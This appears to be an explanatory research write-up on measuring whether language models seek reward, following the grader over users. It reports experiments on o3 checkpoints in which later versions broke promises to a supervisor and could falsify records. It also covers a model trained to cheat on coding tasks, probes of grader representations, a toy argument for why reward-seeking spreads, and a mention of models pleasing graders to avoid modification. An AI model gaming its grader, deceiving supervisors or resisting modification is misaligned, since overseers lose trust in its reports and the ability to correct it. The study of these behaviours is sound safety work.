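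They did this by fine-tuning two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one way of writing a loop in Python and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. If R is how often a copy uses style f, the measure is

R(grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative) − R(grader prefers the alternative, users prefer f).

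A positive difference means that the model tends to follow the grader. The grader's and the users' preferences have to change together because a model trained only on the grader's preferences may learn that users want the same thing. The documents describe preferences but never show a model acting on them, so there is no behaviour to imitate.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. They tested three features of coding style and compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions followed the grader more than the earlier ones. Results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that the later versions were simply better at absorbing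 documents.

Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, grader rewards honesty |
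|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and a second test, in which the model could falsify records, gave a similar result. Documents in which the grader rewards finishing hardly changed how often the late version broke its promise, but documents in which the grader rewards honesty made it do so much less often. The late version was more honest than the early one when given the honesty documents, and much less honest when given the others.

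To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure mostly identified whom each copy had been trained to please, except that the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. It favoured the grader by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the same kind of training raised the average only from 2 to 15 points.

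Researchers may also be able to read a model's beliefs about the grader from its internal representations. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, in which probes could distinguish easily exploited environments from others, and the distinction grew during training. Steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward, which suggests that the model was using the representation, at least partly, to earn reward.

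### Why reward-seeking might spread

The o3 result comes from a single training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. Olmo may not seek reward, but Højmark and colleagues, who had needed many attempts to get reliable results from their documents, warned that a null result on a new model could come from a poor set-up.

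Models might also differ because some had more varied training. The essay *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely, even if it is rare at first.

The argument holds in a simple case where a model can earn reward either through a narrow habit that works in only one environment or through reward-seeking (working out what the grader wants), which works in all of them. Each narrow habit starts with a weight of 100, and reward-seeking starts with a weight of 1. Each round of training doubles the weight of every strategy that works in that round's environment.

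With 20 rounds in one environment, both weights double 20 times and the habit stays ahead by 100 to 1. If the same 20 rounds are split evenly across ten environments, each habit doubles twice and reaches 400, while reward-seeking doubles 20 times and passes a million. The example assumes that reward-seeking learned in one environment transfers fully to the others, which may not happen in real training. It also leaves out doing the task as intended, which could be a general strategy too and would gain just as much from variety wherever the grader is accurate.

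Researchers are starting to measure these pressures. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), from Apollo Research with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework for describing which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework is meant to replace arguments like the one above with measurements.

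Even a clear rise in grader-following would not show why a model follows the grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that caring about reward in the current episode is only one of several similar motivations, and that others are at least comparably plausible and carry different risks. For example, a model might please its grader to avoid being modified. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count that as reward-seeking too, because both kinds of model act on what they believe the grader rewards. The two would behave differently once the grader could no longer affect anything the model cares about, since a model that pleased it only for protection would have no reason to continue.
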